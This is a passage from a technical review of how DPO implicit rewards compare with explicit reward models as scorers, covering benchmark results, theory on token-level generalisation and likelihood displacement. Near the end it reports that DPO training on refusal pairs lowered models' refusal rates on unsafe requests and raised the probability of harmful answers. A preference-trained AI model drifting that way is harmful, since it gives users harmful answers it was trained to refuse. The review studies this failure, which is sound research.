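Data from another source differ in many ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two tests with tighter controls, using only Gemma-2B. To test a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with both sets labelled by the same group of annotators. To test a shift in responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its validation prompts with new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs, following the procedure used for the original dataset.

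The explicit model was more accurate under both shifts. The response test isolates a single shift better than the prompt test. Changing the prompts also changed the responses, because a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post. The response test is also closer to how developers use these scorers, because a scorer trained on a fixed set of responses is often used to score the output of a newer model.

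#### Different training settings

The two kinds of scorer were trained with different settings. The explicit models made one pass through the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. The DPO models made two passes at $1\times10^{-6}$, with $\beta=0.03$. Lin and colleagues chose these values through a grid search with the Gemma models on UltraFeedback, keeping the settings that scored best on its validation pairs.

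Tuning each method separately is reasonable, and it avoids the objection to the summarisation study. But the settings that work best on familiar data may not work best on unfamiliar data, and a second pass through the training set gives the DPO models more opportunity to learn its quirks. This could explain some of the gap.

Their search included DPO settings closer to the explicit model's. With Gemma-7B, one pass at the explicit model's learning rate gave a DPO accuracy of 80.0%, only half a point below the best DPO setting. Testing that version on the other datasets would have shown how much the extra pass mattered. The settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the summarisation study found a gap in the same direction with one pass for both models.

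#### Using each scorer to label new training data

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference in accuracy affects the models that developers eventually release. In *iterative DPO*, a model generates new responses, a scorer labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The scorer can be an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of the DPO model from the first round.

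They trained both scorers from Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback. The current model then wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response. They ran two rounds and measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Scorer that labels the new pairs | Before DPO | After first DPO training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
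|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit model raised the win rate by 3.8 points and the implicit reward by only 1.0, a large difference for two scorers a few points apart in accuracy. One possible reason is that each new pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses. A scorer that ranks most pairs correctly but occasionally gives a bad response a very high score will put that response into the training data as the preferred one. The experiment covers one small model, and the published win rates have no error bars, so the ratio between the two gains may not carry over to larger models.

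### Matching a response to a request

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied whether scorers adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of the benchmark's 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technicality. They then generated a prompt for each response that made it the most suitable of the four. In one example, all four responses define armed robbery. A terse, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, casual one suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so there are 12 prompts per task.

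Each response is the right answer to three of the 12 prompts and a wrong answer to the other nine, so a scorer can't beat guessing by judging general quality alone. A scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly and pick the right response 25% of the time.

Among the 24 scorers in the evaluation were the explicit reward model and the DPO model from Tülu 3 8B:

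| Measure | Chance | DPO model | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a pair | 50% | 55.38% | 62.68% |
| Picking the best of four | 25% | 31.07% | 39.26% |

The explicit model scored higher than the DPO model in all four subject areas, by 5 points on reasoning pairs and by 6 to 9 points on writing, chat and safety. The DPO model scored only slightly better than a scorer that was not given the request. Even the best explicit model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked only 69.97% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 49.16% of the time.

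Zhou and Li say that the two Tülu scorers share a backbone (the underlying language model), but do not say whether the scorers were trained on the same preference data, so part of the 7-point gap could come from differences in the data. Their comparison is less controlled than Lin and colleagues', though it uses a newer model.

The benchmark also tests only part of what a scorer needs to do. Zhou and Li filtered out low-quality responses and checked the reasoning answers for correctness, so the four responses to each task differ mainly in style. A scorer could do badly on the benchmark and still be good at spotting factual errors.

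### When style misleads

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested how well scorers spot errors and reached the opposite conclusion about DPO. They were concerned that many benchmarks pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, which lets a scorer do well by recognising the strong model's style. In their benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both responses for most pairs, and the rejected one contains a mistake.

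In one example, two responses are identical except that the correct one says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the incorrect one says it illustrates quantum entanglement. An explicit reward model gave them almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect response.

Liu and colleagues prepared every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response is more elaborate in three of these, the styles match in three, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in three. A scorer that judged only by style and favoured elaborate responses would rank the first group correctly and the last group incorrectly.

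A matched comparison used explicit reward models and DPO models from the Tülu 2.5 series, all with 13 billion parameters. It included one model of each kind for each of four preference datasets, which the Tülu developers had cut to 60,000 examples each. Each cell below gives the DPO model's accuracy first and the explicit model's second.

| Training data | Style favours the correct response | Same style | Style favours the incorrect response | Average |
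|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53.6% / 69.2% | 63.0% / 61.4% | 69.6% / 49.7% | 62.1% / 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 79.5% / 86.7% | 63.0% / 60.3% | 37.2% / 23.7% | 59.9% / 56.9% |
| Nectar | 86.7% / 61.5% | 64.3% / 55.5% | 25.4% / 45.4% | 58.8% / 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 82.8% / 87.0% | 60.2% / 54.2% | 29.5% / 15.5% | 57.5% / 52.2% |

The DPO models have the higher average in all four cases, by 2 to 5 points. They also score higher in every case when the styles match. When style favours the incorrect response, they score higher on three datasets but much lower on Nectar.

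A scorer can do well in that column without ignoring style. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF was more accurate on the hard comparisons, where style favours the incorrect response, than on the easy ones, where style favours the correct response, so it appears to score short, plain responses higher. A scorer that ignored style would be equally accurate on both. Judged by the gap between the two columns, the DPO model is less biased on HH-RLHF, StackExchange and Arena, and much more biased on Nectar. Even on the first three datasets it is far from neutral, with gaps of 16, 42 and 53 points.

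Chat accounts for about 70% of the DPO models' lead across the four datasets. It has only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts, but the average gives equal weight to chat, mathematics, code and safety. In mathematics and code, all eight scorers were between 48% and 54%, so neither type of scorer could reliably distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The test prompts were the same for all four datasets, so the datasets do not independently confirm the chat result.

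The implicit reward's accuracy depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues left it out and ranked responses by the policy's probability alone, the DPO models' average accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, to between 45% and 54%. The DPO models were then less accurate than the explicit models on all four datasets.

### Why the results differ

Style can explain part of the disagreement. Longer, more polished responses often win in ordinary preference data, so a scorer that favours them will agree with the labels more often. This preference doesn't help on RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style as often as the right one. If explicit models rely more heavily on style, they should do better on ordinary test sets and worse on RM-Bench, and both results can be correct. The StackExchange and Arena figures fit this account well, since the explicit models lead when style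 helps and trail when it misleads.

The Nectar figures contradict this, though, because the DPO model depends more on style there. Style also cannot explain why the DPO models were more accurate when both responses had the same style.

Those same-style pairs also share the most wording. In same-style chat comparisons, the DPO models scored between 64% and 76% and the explicit models between 48% and 67%. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, when two responses share most of their text, most of the contributions should nearly cancel, leaving those from the few words that differ. An explicit model has to capture the same small difference in a single hidden representation. This might make the implicit reward better at detecting a wrong word in an otherwise good answer.

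Results on RewardBench give this idea little support. The benchmark's reasoning section consists largely of code in which the two versions differ by only one or two tokens. When Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B scorers on that section, the explicit model was more accurate than the DPO model after training on UltraFeedback (83.0% against 71.7%) and on HH-RLHF (70.3% against 65.0%). The DPO model was more accurate only after training on Arena conversations (73.6% against 62.0%).

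Results from the same scorers give some support to the explanation based on misleading appearances. RewardBench's Chat Hard section contains many responses that look good but answer a slightly different question. On this section, the DPO model scored higher than the explicit model after training on HH-RLHF (47.7% against 40.4%) and slightly higher after training on Arena (37.5% against 35.9%), but lower after training on UltraFeedback (39.1% against 46.6%). All six scores are below chance, so they show at most that the DPO models were sometimes misled less often.

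Another possibility is that the explicit models in RM-Bench's matched comparison were weak. Their averages ranged from 52.2% to 60.1%, while the best explicit model in the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 70.1% with fewer parameters. Newer base models and better data probably account for much of the gap, and a DPO model might benefit from them too. But Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of scorer before comparing them, whereas Liu and colleagues used models that others had already trained. Running Lin and colleagues' scorers on RM-Bench would help separate the effect of the test from that of the training.

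It is also unclear which benchmark to trust more. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on each benchmark with the performance of policies trained against those models, and found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual threshold, though the one for RM-Bench comes close. The comparison covers only four reward models, all of them explicit, so it does not show that an implicit reward with a high RM-Bench score would train a better policy.

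The kind of shift also seems to matter. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit reward models on paraphrased or translated responses, but comparably or more accurate when the test moved to mathematics or code. The datasets that Lin and colleagues used to test generalisation mix changes of subject with changes of wording, so a single average over them can hide two opposite effects.

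## Why the implicit reward generalises differently

Explicit reward models and implicit rewards rank new pairs differently even after the same training. Razin and colleagues argue that this is because an explicit model applies what it learns to responses with a similar meaning, whereas the implicit reward depends much more on whether a new response contains the same tokens as the training responses.

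### How one training step changes other scores

Razin and colleagues analyse how one gradient step on a preference pair with prompt $x$ changes the score of a different response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They hold the network's hidden representations fixed to keep the formulas simple, so only the last layer learns. That layer is the list of weights $u$ in an explicit reward model and the unembedding matrix in a language model. The unembedding matrix turns a hidden representation into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities.

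For the explicit model, the score of the new response changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's weight in the gradient, a weight that is always positive. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The new response gains if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The new response's wording affects this only through its representation. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain too.

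For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\big[S(y^+)-S(y^-)\big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\rho_{k,l}(v)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\,h_{x,v_{<l}}\big\rangle .$$

The double sum compares every token of the new response with every token of a training response $v$. Each comparison starts from the similarity of the two contexts, meaning the text that precedes each token, and multiplies it by a coefficient:

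$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi_\theta(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<l}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms are the probabilities of each token appearing in the other's place, and the last measures how much the model's predictions overlap in the two contexts. When the tokens match, the coefficient is positive. When they differ, it can be negative, most likely when either token would have fitted in the other's place, as with synonyms.

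Suppose a prompt has one-token answers, and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 40% and "no" 10%. Training then takes one step on a pair in which "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected.

| Answer being scored | Coefficient with "yes" (chosen) | Coefficient with "no" (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| "certainly" | −0.48 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
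| "no" | −0.18 | 1.22 | −1.40 |

The training step lowers the implicit reward of "certainly", even though it means the same as the chosen answer, "yes". Probabilities must add up to one, so some of the probability that "yes" gains comes from "certainly". An explicit reward model could raise the scores of both.

### Tokens that never appear in training

The example also shows why the implicit reward can fail to separate good answers from bad ones. For any token other than "yes" or "no", the difference in the last column is the probability of "no" minus the probability of "yes", or −0.40. "Certainly" and "nope" therefore lose the same amount, and their implicit rewards stay equal.

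Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 turns this into a general result. It assumes that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training response is one token long;
- both kinds of scorer are able to rank the whole training set correctly;
- training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate.

The test pairs also consist of one-token responses, none of which appear as responses in training. Under these conditions, both scorers eventually rank the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, because it scores the two responses in each pair equally and a tie counts as half.

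The explicit model can do better, depending on its representations. Let $u^*$ be the smallest weight vector that scores every chosen training response at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. This could include every test pair if the representations place "certainly" near "yes" and "nope" near "no". The theorem does not guarantee any correct test rankings if the representations are poorly organised.

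The theorem's assumptions are far from ordinary training, which changes the representations and uses long responses that share many common words. The theorem also concerns new responses rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues contrast it with Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

### Agreeing in different words

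Razin and colleagues tested the idea with all parameters free to change, using prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of scorer on 80 prompts, using four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds. They then replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

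Both scorers ranked every pair of original answers correctly, including those for 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the ties in Theorem 2 would give, so something must have made the implicit reward favour the wrong paraphrases. Their first words may be partly responsible. Half of the rejected training answers begin with "My", as do both of the agreeing paraphrases. The disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I", which no training answer does. Training that makes "My" an unlikely first word would lower the scores of the agreeing paraphrases whatever came next. The result still supports the claim that the implicit reward depends on tokens, but different paraphrases might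 have produced an accuracy closer to 50%.

### Results on ordinary preference data

Razin and colleagues then trained six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat data (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). They tested each scorer on familiar data from the same source as the training pairs, on data with different wording but the same subject (a token-level shift), and on data about a different subject (a domain shift).

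For the chat models, the token-level shift was a set of test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 kept the original meaning. The domain shift was two mathematics datasets and one code dataset. For the mathematics models, the token-level shift was a second mathematics dataset, and the domain shift was code and all the versions of the chat data. The table gives accuracies averaged over models and datasets.

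| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The clearest support for their account is the token-level shift in mathematics, where the implicit reward's accuracy drops from 97% to about chance and the explicit model loses no accuracy. However, the explicit model probably didn't reach 98.8% by checking the mathematics, because it had trained on only 1,000 pairs, and both kinds of scorer were close to chance in mathematics on RM-Bench, which controls for style. Some other feature probably separates correct from incorrect solutions in both datasets, and the explicit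 model still detects it when the wording changes.

The chat results support this explanation less clearly. The explicit model is more accurate than the implicit reward under the token-level shift, but it loses 8.7 points of accuracy there while the implicit reward loses 4.4, so its lead shrinks from 10.6 points on the familiar test to 6.3. Razin and colleagues reply that the familiar test is closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift, because held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This is reasonable, but it means the paraphrases and translations add less evidence than the label "token-level shift" suggests.

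The 10.6-point gap on familiar data is also much larger than the near tie that Lin and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback.

They also tested other possible causes. An explicit model uses the representation of the complete response, whereas the implicit reward depends on representations at every step and subtracts a term for the reference model. The gap remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of all intermediate tokens, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

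A third kind of scorer prompts the language model with the question of whether a response is correct and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. This scorer has no added linear layer, yet it handled token-level shifts much as the explicit reward model did. The important difference therefore seems to be whether a score depends on the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

### Why the implicit reward wins under one domain shift

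The chat-trained implicit reward beat the explicit model by almost 10 points on mathematics and code. The token-level account explains why an explicit model might have no advantage there, since similar representations are less useful when the subject changes. It does not explain why the implicit reward should be better, which Razin and colleagues leave to future work.

One possible explanation is that the explicit model generalises too readily. If it learns from chat data that good responses are long or polished, it may apply the same preference to mathematical solutions, where it doesn't help. A score tied to particular tokens would transfer less of that preference to a new subject. This would fit the RM-Bench results in which explicit models did worse when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, but not the results for models trained on Nectar.

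But the advantage may not be general. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B scorers, also trained on UltraFeedback, gave the opposite result on RewardBench's reasoning section, which includes mathematics and code. The two studies therefore disagree on overlapping test data. The small training set may be responsible here too. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, neither scorer did much better than chance on the other subjects.

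### The rival explanation: writing is harder than judging

Another explanation is that a model trained with DPO may have a harder task to learn than an explicit reward model. It has to write responses, while the reward model only has to judge them, and judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes less work than solving it.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, developed this idea to explain why RLHF usually works better than DPO. This is puzzling because a reward model trained on a set of preference pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new responses and scoring them with that model adds none. They also proved that RLHF and DPO should arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions,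 optimisation is perfect, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the solution.

They reproduced the puzzle with Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. They used the same starting model and preference pairs to train both a DPO policy and an explicit reward model. They then ran a round of iterative DPO, using the reward model to pick the best and worst of 25 new summaries per post. The policy improved without any new human labels.

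Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward behind people's preferences is often simpler than the best policy for it, and that neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions. If so, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward model, and the second stage searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. With unlimited data, RLHF's advantage should disappear.

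They apply the same reasoning to scoring accuracy. On held-out summaries, the explicit reward model was more accurate than a scorer that summed the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model, and that scorer was more accurate than the DPO implicit reward. In their view, a score built from token probabilities has to capture how good each partial response is likely to become, which is more complex to learn than the quality of a finished response.

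The hypothesis also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which makes writing almost as easy as judging. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A scorer would need to have learned the human summary for every post, and a model that had learned it could write it out. In both cases, the extra round of training with the reward model brought little or no improvement.

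*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, makes a similar argument. It reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that fitting the DPO objective requires a larger model. It also reports that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. This last point is closer to Razin and colleagues' account.

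The workshop study proposes removing the softmax step (with its logarithm) from the implicit reward. The formulas above suggest that, with fixed representations, $\rho$ would then be 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others, so learning "yes" would no longer lower the score of "certainly", but would not raise it either. In the one-token setting of Theorem 2, the change would make no difference, because the softmax's normalising term already cancels between the two responses in a pair.

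### Scoring without being able to write

Razin and colleagues reply that a model can score answers well through the implicit reward without learning to produce them. In their terms, a scorer is a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it gives every correct answer a score at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Theorem 1 states that the implicit reward can meet this standard even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer satisfies

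$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference model's probability for every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct answer then scores exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect one.

With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.7, the factor is about 1,100. If the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, the new policy has a chance of about one in a billion. The new policy would therefore almost never solve the problem itself, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

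This is possible because the constructed policy hardly differs from the reference model near the start of an answer. Its token probabilities change noticeably only once enough of the answer is written that the reference model would have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of finishing it correctly. Most of a correct answer's score comes from those late tokens. But to write the answer, the policy would have to get the early tokens right, and it is hardly better at those than the reference model.

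The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that DPO training finds it. To test whether training does, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one in a large network is believed to be hard. The training set had 1,000 networks with 10 points each. Each chosen response was a valid route, and each rejected response was an invalid one.

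On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. The researchers also sampled one route from the DPO model for each training and test network, and none of the routes was valid.

Checking the routes may have been fairly easy. If the rejected routes were random orderings of the points, a typical one would use about six nonexistent connections, and a scorer could reject it without examining every step. The test also suits the implicit reward because every route uses the same ten numbers, so no tokens are unfamiliar. Still, the test shows that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them.

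### What the reply leaves open

Theorem 1 and the Hamiltonian test show that an implicit reward can score well even when its policy cannot write good answers. In the test, the DPO model scores routes almost perfectly but never produces one. This does not refute Swamy and colleagues' main claim, which is about the quality of what trained policies write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between writing and judging may explain why DPO policies often fall behind RLHF policies. They add that reliance on particular tokens could be a second cause.

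Even if the implicit reward can learn to score responses well, it may need more data or a larger network to do so. One successful experiment on a synthetic task does not rule this out for ordinary preferences.

The two accounts make different predictions for very short responses. Swamy and colleagues expect a reward and its best policy to be equally hard to learn when a response is a single token. Theorem 2 implies a large difference in that case if the test uses new tokens. The two-word experiment by Swamy and colleagues measured whether policies improved, so it does not show which account is right. Comparing the accuracy of both scorers on short answers with unfamiliar words would be a more direct test.

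### Limited capacity and limited data

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when a network is too limited to represent what it should learn. They first assumed unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
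|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the bottom-right case, the two methods tie if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. So limited capacity does not always favour explicit reward models. A small or poorly trained reward model can lose information that DPO would have used.

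Shi and colleagues nevertheless expect the policy to run out of capacity first, because it has to learn a value for each token. For the last token of a response, this value is the reward itself. For an earlier token, it is

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q^*(s)/\beta}\Big],$$

where $s$ is the next token as the reference model would choose it. Suppose a good ending earns a reward of 0.2, a bad one earns 0, and $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model would add the good ending 10% of the time, the token before it has a value of about 0.05. If it would do so 90% of the time, the value is about 0.19. The reward is the same in both cases, but the policy also has to learn the reference model's habits. An explicit reward model can ignore them.

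This matters most when data are scarce. Shi and colleagues analysed an artificial task with two-token responses, where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the part of the reward that has to be learned. They proved that, with $n$ preference pairs, the squared error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while an explicit reward model can reach about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the explicit model's error would be about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

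The result relies on an estimation method that limits the explicit model to $k$ features, which ordinary reward model training does not do. Shi and colleagues also give a guarantee for a computationally practical method, but its error shrinks only like $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which in the example is about eight times larger than $d/n$. Their lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$, and in that range the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. Razin and colleagues likewise object that the result needs an unusual kind of reward model and a training method tailored to the true reward.

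In the accompanying experiment, which is closer to practice, Shi and colleagues trained both scorers from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit one when there were fewer pairs.

This supports the suspicion that using only 2,000 training pairs widened the gap in Razin and colleagues' chat results. But scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues still found a gap with more than 92,000 pairs. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, policies trained with the reward model also kept a win-rate advantage of roughly 10 to 12 points, whichever fraction of the data they used.

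### When a low loss still gives the wrong ranking

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) identifies a weakness that both kinds of scorer share. Training minimises the smooth loss $-\log\sigma$ as a substitute for the number of wrongly ranked pairs, which is hard to minimise directly. Theorem 4.3 of the paper shows that, for neural networks, getting close to the lowest achievable loss does not in general guarantee getting close to the lowest achievable number of errors.

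The problem arises when two responses are so similar that no setting of the network's parameters can give them very different scores. Suppose the largest possible difference between their scores is 0.01. A model that ranks the pair correctly by that margin has a loss of 0.688, and one that ranks it incorrectly by the same margin has a loss of 0.698. If all the data consisted of such pairs, the two models would have almost the same loss, but the first would have an accuracy of 100% and the second 0%.

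The paper's abstract misleadingly describes the result as driving the loss "to zero" while the ranking error stays high. In the proof, the difference between the model's loss and the best achievable loss approaches zero, but the loss itself stays near $\log 2$, or 0.693. A pair whose loss is below that value always has the correct ranking.

Many near-ties are harmless, because choosing the worse of two close paraphrases makes little difference. Near-ties matter when a small change in wording makes an answer false. In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, for instance, an explicit reward model scored the correct and incorrect versions almost equally.

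Mohri and Zhong also prove a more favourable result for a finite set of pairs with consistent, noise-free labels. If the network can rank all of them correctly and scale up its outputs without limit, it can widen every margin until a low loss guarantees a correct ranking. The result covers only pairs from that set, so it doesn't guarantee that new responses will be ranked correctly.

To fix this, they require a minimum margin between the scores of the two responses in each pair. A fixed margin would train the model to score responses differently even when they mean the same thing, so their method, SA-DPO, uses a larger margin when the responses differ more in meaning. They report that it outperformed DPO and SimPO, with a win rate of 58.5% in direct comparisons of generated responses. That figure measures how well the trained models write, so it doesn't show how much the margin improves them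 as scorers.

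## Good responses that receive low implicit rewards

A good response can receive a low implicit reward because the scores rank responses to the same prompt incorrectly, or because scores for different prompts are not comparable. Incorrect ranking matters when someone picks the best of several responses to a prompt. If scores are not comparable across prompts, keeping only responses above a fixed cut-off can exclude good ones, even when the ranking within every prompt is perfect.

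Unfamiliar wording causes some of the errors in ranking responses to the same prompt, as the previous section explained. Others arise because training can lower the scores of both responses in a pair, or because the score is a sum over every token in a response.

### When both scores fall

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. Training can widen this margin by lowering both rewards, as long as the rejected response's reward falls further.

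Suppose that, with $\beta=0.1$, a good response scores −1.0 after training and a bad one scores −4.0. The margin is 3, so the pair is ranked correctly and its loss is only about 0.05. Yet the policy is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the good response. A mediocre response that appeared in no training pair, and whose probability has not changed, scores 0, so it would be chosen over both. Adding a constant to the scores would not help, because it would change all three equally.

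The lost probability has to go somewhere. Because the policy's probabilities sum to one, its implicit rewards always satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big]=1.$$

If some responses score below zero, others must therefore score above it, and these may be responses that no preference pair ever covered.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the probability of chosen responses *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

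*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proved that the DPO loss can approach its minimum even when almost all the probability goes to responses outside the data. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, provided the chosen ones keep some probability, however small. A larger $\beta$ can slow this process but does not change the end result.

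### Measured falls

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a simple setting, training each model on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts. The implicit rewards are approximate, calculated from those averages with $\beta=0.1$.

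| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Implicit reward | Opposite answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | −0.44 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | −0.04 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | −0.09 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | −0.35 | none reported |

The OLMo result reproduces the three-response example with real scores. "No" scores higher than "Never", so the training pair is correctly ranked, but "Yes" has gained probability and scores higher than both. In the last row, the fall in probability is just as large but mostly harmless, because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case.

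They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses each model had written itself. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. They did not use the implicit reward to rank refusals against harmful answers. But a refusal that has lost probability has a negative implicit reward by definition, and some harmful answers must have gained probability.

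The probability of chosen responses can also keep falling as training continues. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, so more training would have made their scores worse.

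An implicit reward can fall during training and still be positive. In a vision-language model described in *ACPO* (2026), the average reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. At +2, the chosen responses were still more probable than before training.

### Why chosen responses lose probability

Training on pairs of similar responses is the best-supported cause. Each token has a vector in the unembedding matrix, and a training step on a one-token pair moves the prompt's hidden representation in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way, whether or not the token resembles the chosen one.

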